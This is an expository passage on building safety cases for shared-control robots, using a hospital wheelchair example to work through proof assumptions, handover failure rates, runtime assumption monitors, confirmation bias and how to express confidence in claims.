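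A diagram in correct notation can still contain a bad argument. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, and the international standard for assurance cases defines their structure but sets no requirements for the quality of their content, according to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering*.

### York's guidance for robots that work with people

The University of York has published guidance on safety controllers like the one described for the welding cell in the section on synthesis. *Verification of deciding requirements*, by Gleirscher and Calinescu, sets out the same method in general form, from modelling the shared tasks and hazards to selecting and verifying a controller. The method produces evidence that a model of the controller meets its requirements. This evidence depends on the sensors reporting correctly, the machines obeying the controller's signals, and the operator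 behaving "within reasonable limits", which Gleirscher and Calinescu explain as "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour".

Engineers can test sensors and machines against numerical limits, but they cannot test whether human behaviour is "reasonable" until somebody defines the word. The welding-cell controller ignored a second operator who did nothing extreme or impossible. A better assumption would be that at most one person is in the cell while the welder is active, because a sensor at the entrance could check it.

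York also has two wider methods. AMLAS covers components that use machine learning, such as a neural network that recognises doors, and concentrates on whether the training and test data are suitable. SACE covers the whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe in the conditions its designers defined and that it remains safe if it leaves them. For a wheelchair designed for level floors, the second claim would cover what happens on a ramp.

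SACE requires engineers to examine each transition into and out of those conditions, and between autonomous and non-autonomous operation. Its general model has no state in which a person and the automation steer together, so a team developing a wheelchair would have to add one. They could then examine, for instance, what happens if the obstacle sensor fails while the user is pushing the joystick forward and relying on the chair to brake.

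SACE accepts testing, formal verification or both as evidence, but it advises using formal methods with caution and combining them with testing. A team that uses a proof must justify that the formula captures the intended safety requirement and that the model is close enough to the real system.

### A safety case for a shared wheelchair

Suppose a hospital wants to lend patients a wheelchair that blends their joystick commands with those of a route planner. A safety filter checks the blended command. The top claim is that the chair is acceptably safe for trained patients to drive on the hospital's level, dry floors at up to 1.5 metres per second. For collisions with walls and furniture, the team divides it into four claims:

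| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Filter.** The chair stops before any fixed obstacle, whatever the user does with the joystick, if its sensing, delay and braking stay within set limits | Proof |
| **Sensing.** Measured distances are never more than 5 cm too long | Tests on the hospital's walls, doors and furniture |
| **Braking.** The brakes act within 0.3 seconds and slow the chair by at least 1 metre per second squared | Measurements with the heaviest permitted user, worn tyres and a low battery |
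| **Operator.** If the sensor fails and the chair hands over the steering, the user takes over in time | Trials with patients and records from use |

The filter accepts a speed v only if

v · τ + v² / (2a) + e ≤ d

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle, τ is the delay, a is the braking rate and e is the largest sensing error. This is the stopping rule from the section on safety filters, with an allowance added for sensing error. With the limits in the table, the chair may travel at 1.5 metres per second until the measured distance falls to 1.625 metres.

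The proof and the pass criteria for the tests must use the same limits. If the brakes slow the chair at only 0.9 metres per second squared and the sensing error is at its maximum, the chair hits the wall at about 0.47 metres per second despite the proof.

The sensing claim is hard to support with tests alone. If 3,000 independent measurements contain no error above 5 centimetres, the team can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 measurement in 1,000. But if the chair approaches obstacles 20 times an hour and each approach depends on one measurement, there could still be a dangerous error every 50 hours. Glass doors could also cause the same error every time. The team would therefore need a second type of sensor or a bumper that stops the chair on light contact, along with evidence that the addition works.

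The operator claim needs evidence as much as the other three do. When Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, assessed a reactor design, it examined whether the company had identified, analysed and substantiated its "human based safety claims", claims that depend on what people do. A wheelchair team could similarly list every point where its argument requires the user, a nurse or a technician to act.

Such a list is easy to leave incomplete. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 research projects from a York programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Only one, on AI in an ambulance service, used a method for understanding the wider workplace. In a hospital, such a method might reveal that nurses silence the chair's alarm at night or that porters push the chair by hand while its motors are on.

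### Three uses of a human model

A human model can serve as an assumption of a proof, a source of test scenarios or a number in a risk estimate. Each use needs different evidence:

| Use | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of a proof | Pedestrians approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second | Recordings showing that people in this hospital stay within the limit, and checks while the chair is in use |
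| Source of test scenarios | The user pushes the joystick forward just as the chair starts to brake | Reason to think that somebody could do this, and a systematic search for other possibilities |
| Number in a risk estimate | The user fails to take over in 1 of 1,000 handovers | Counts from representative users in realistic conditions, with a margin for uncertainty |

A cautious assumption about pedestrian speed is easier to support but makes the chair less useful. At 1 metre per second, the chair needs 0.85 metres to stop for a wall, including the sensing allowance. Stopping takes 1.3 seconds, in which a pedestrian at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.08 metres. To stop before an approaching pedestrian reaches it, the chair would have to start braking when they are 2.93 metres apart, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor. If the team assumes slower pedestrians, the chair can move more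 freely, but the proof no longer covers someone running to an emergency.

Test scenarios need the least evidence, and the main risk is overlooking one. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests drawing a diagram of what the person and the machine each do and marking every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, engineers consider how the machine's output could be wrong, unstable or unclear, and whether the person might ignore it, rely on it too much or use it for something else.

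The paper's invented example is software that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation is hard to understand, the controller may learn to ignore the software or follow it without understanding. A wheelchair could have the same problem if the on-screen arrow showing its planned route flickers between left and right near a pillar. To test for this, engineers could place a pillar where the two routes around it are almost equally good and watch what users do.

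A risk estimate needs the strongest evidence, because people change and any error in the number changes the result in the same proportion.

### How a handover affects the failure rate

Suppose the wheelchair's sensor fails once in 100 hours of driving, and each time the chair sounds an alarm and hands the steering to the user while it is still moving. The user fails to take over in 1 of 1,000 handovers. The rate of failed handovers is then

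1/100 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour

That rate is ten times the highest allowed for a safety function at performance level d, which is one dangerous failure in a million hours, and 100 times the lowest rate in that level. Performance levels do not apply to people, but the comparison shows how much higher the failure rate can be when a user does a job for which a machine would need level d.

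One failure in 1,000 may also be too optimistic, because it is close to CREAM's estimate for an action under good conditions. Using CREAM's estimate for neutral conditions would raise the rate to one failed handover in 10,000 hours. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from automation. A wheelchair is slower and easier to steer, but a user who takes over only once in 100 hours gets little practice, and people are generally poor at watching for rare events.

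The team could try to show that users are more reliable than this. To meet level d, users could fail in no more than 1 of 10,000 handovers. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 handovers without a failure. At one handover per 100 hours, that is three million hours of driving.

It is much easier to change the design so that the chair stops by itself when the sensor fails and returns control only after the user presses a button. A user who does not respond is then only stuck in the corridor. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) contains a similar requirement, that a robot must remain in a safe state if the transfer of control to a person fails.

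If the automatic stop has 5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, failed handovers cannot cause accidents more often than that, provided someone repairs the chair after the first accident. This rate is within level d even if the user never responds. If the chair also tests the stop after every 10 hours of driving, a fault remains undetected for 5 hours on average. The sensor has about a 5% chance of failing in that time, so the rate falls to 0.25 per 10 million hours. These figures assume that the stop and the sensor fail independently. If one loose power cable can disable both, the second figure is far too low.

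Designers should therefore arrange the system so that an operator's mistake causes a delay rather than an injury. This works only if stopping is safe. A wheelchair between closing lift doors may need a different response, such as creeping forward at very low speed.

### Checking assumptions while the chair is in use

Brake tests before delivery do not show how well the brakes work a year later. An assumption monitor is software that keeps checking whether an assumption still holds. It should react before the limit in the proof, so that the system has time to respond:

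| Assumption | What the chair measures | Monitor fires at | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of at least 1.0 m/s² | Slowing during a daily brake test | 1.1 m/s² | Drive slowly and call a technician |
| Delay of at most 0.3 s | Time from command to braking | 0.27 s | Stop |
| Sensing error of at most 5 cm | Disagreement between two types of sensor | 4 cm | Stop and try again |
| User responds to alarms within 2 s | Response time, averaged over a week | 1.5 s | Ask staff to reassess the user |

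The daily brake test is necessary because gentle stops in normal driving do not show how hard the chair can brake. If the monitor fires, the chair can recalculate its speed limits using a braking rate of 0.6 metres per second squared and cap its speed at 0.8 metres per second. It then needs 0.77 metres to stop, plus the sensing allowance. The same proof applies with the new value, as long as the brakes achieve at least that rate.

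The response to a failed assumption must not depend on that assumption. If there are signs that the user is inattentive, handing them the steering would be a poor response. It would be safer for the chair to slow down or stop, and for staff to find out why the user is responding more slowly.

Monitors can also fail. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether a system could detect too early, too late or not at all that it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. It may also switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary. A wheelchair that alternates between assisted and manual steering every few seconds would confuse its user, so the chair should require several good measurements in a row before it resumes assistance. Frequent false alarms are dangerous too, because nurses may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

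Some monitors are designed to predict whether a person is ready. Preston and colleagues describe SafeSCAD, a project that trained a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take over from an automated car. A car could use such a prediction to avoid handing control to a driver who is not ready. The safety case would then have to show how often the network wrongly predicts that a driver is ready, and AMLAS could guide that argument.

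Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept recommendations. If a wheelchair user who usually corrects the planned route several times a day accepts every route for a month, the planner may have improved or the user may have stopped paying attention, so the change is worth investigating.

A technician can repair one chair with worn brakes, but if ten chairs brake poorly in the same corridor, the claim about the hospital's floors is probably false, and the team must correct the safety case. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose reviewing assumptions about human interaction at regular intervals and whenever a warning sign appears. Their method assesses how well a design helps people anticipate and control what happens next, and records the conditions under which each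 assumption holds.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson is a leading critic of safety cases. One of the main criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is that they invite confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias and argues that rules based on past experience would be more effective.

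The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. As Hawkins recounts, the official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Both supporters and critics of safety cases can therefore cite the Nimrod, either to show why they matter or how badly they work in practice.

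Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, but they reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying research has shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

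Leveson's alternative works best where there is long experience with similar machines. A new way of sharing control has little accident history to derive rules from, so its designers need their own argument that it is safe, and a way to make that argument less biased.

Hawkins would require developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, well before an independent review. A challenge can rebut a claim by giving evidence that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence offered for it does not support it. A recorded collision with a glass door would rebut the claim about the wheelchair's sensing. Discovering that all the sensor tests took place at night would only undercut it, because the claim might still be true in sunlight.

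The developers can respond by showing that the challenge is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an operational argument, or monitoring for the problem in use. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump whose list of hazards leaves out allergic reactions to its materials. Experience with earlier pumps reveals the omission, and the developers add the hazard. The example is not a trial, so it does not show how many omissions the method would catch in a real project.

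Developers are likely to miss problems even when they challenge their own work, so other people still need to challenge it. A hospital could ask a second team to write a counter-case arguing that the wheelchair is unsafe, which would give that team a reason to look for contrary evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes counter-cases as part of Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that requires engineers to look for reasons to doubt a claim.

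Writing the doubts down also lets a reader see which ones remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score in which 9|10 means that engineers have resolved nine of ten recorded doubts. The score can mislead, because adding and resolving five trivial doubts raises it to 14|15 without making the chair any safer, and the one unresolved doubt might be that the sensor cannot detect glass. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore relates confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

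### False confidence from a proof

A proof can make a safety case look stronger than it is, because readers may extend their confidence in the mathematics to claims that the proof does not cover. One remedy is to state the confidence in each claim separately. Suppose reviewers judge the probability that each of the wheelchair's original four claims is false:

| Claim | Probability that it is false |
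|---|---|
| Filter | 0.1% |
| Sensing | 5% |
| Braking | 2% |
| Operator | 10% |

If the top claim follows from these four claims, the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the doubts about them, 17.1%, whether or not those doubts are related. Removing all doubt about the proof would lower this limit only to 17%. Making the chair stop before each handover would help far more, because the team would replace the claim about the operator with one about the automatic stop, which is much easier to test.

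These percentages are judgements, and they leave out the possibility that the four claims are not enough: none of the claims covers a foot caught under the chair, for example. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes calculating confidence as a research topic and notes that the assessment is often qualitative. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. A short description of the evidence beside each claim may therefore be more useful than a percentage. For the wheelchair, the descriptions could state that the proof covers only fixed obstacles, that the sensor tests included 40 doors but no glass ones, and that the 12 patients in the handover trials were all in their first week with the chair.
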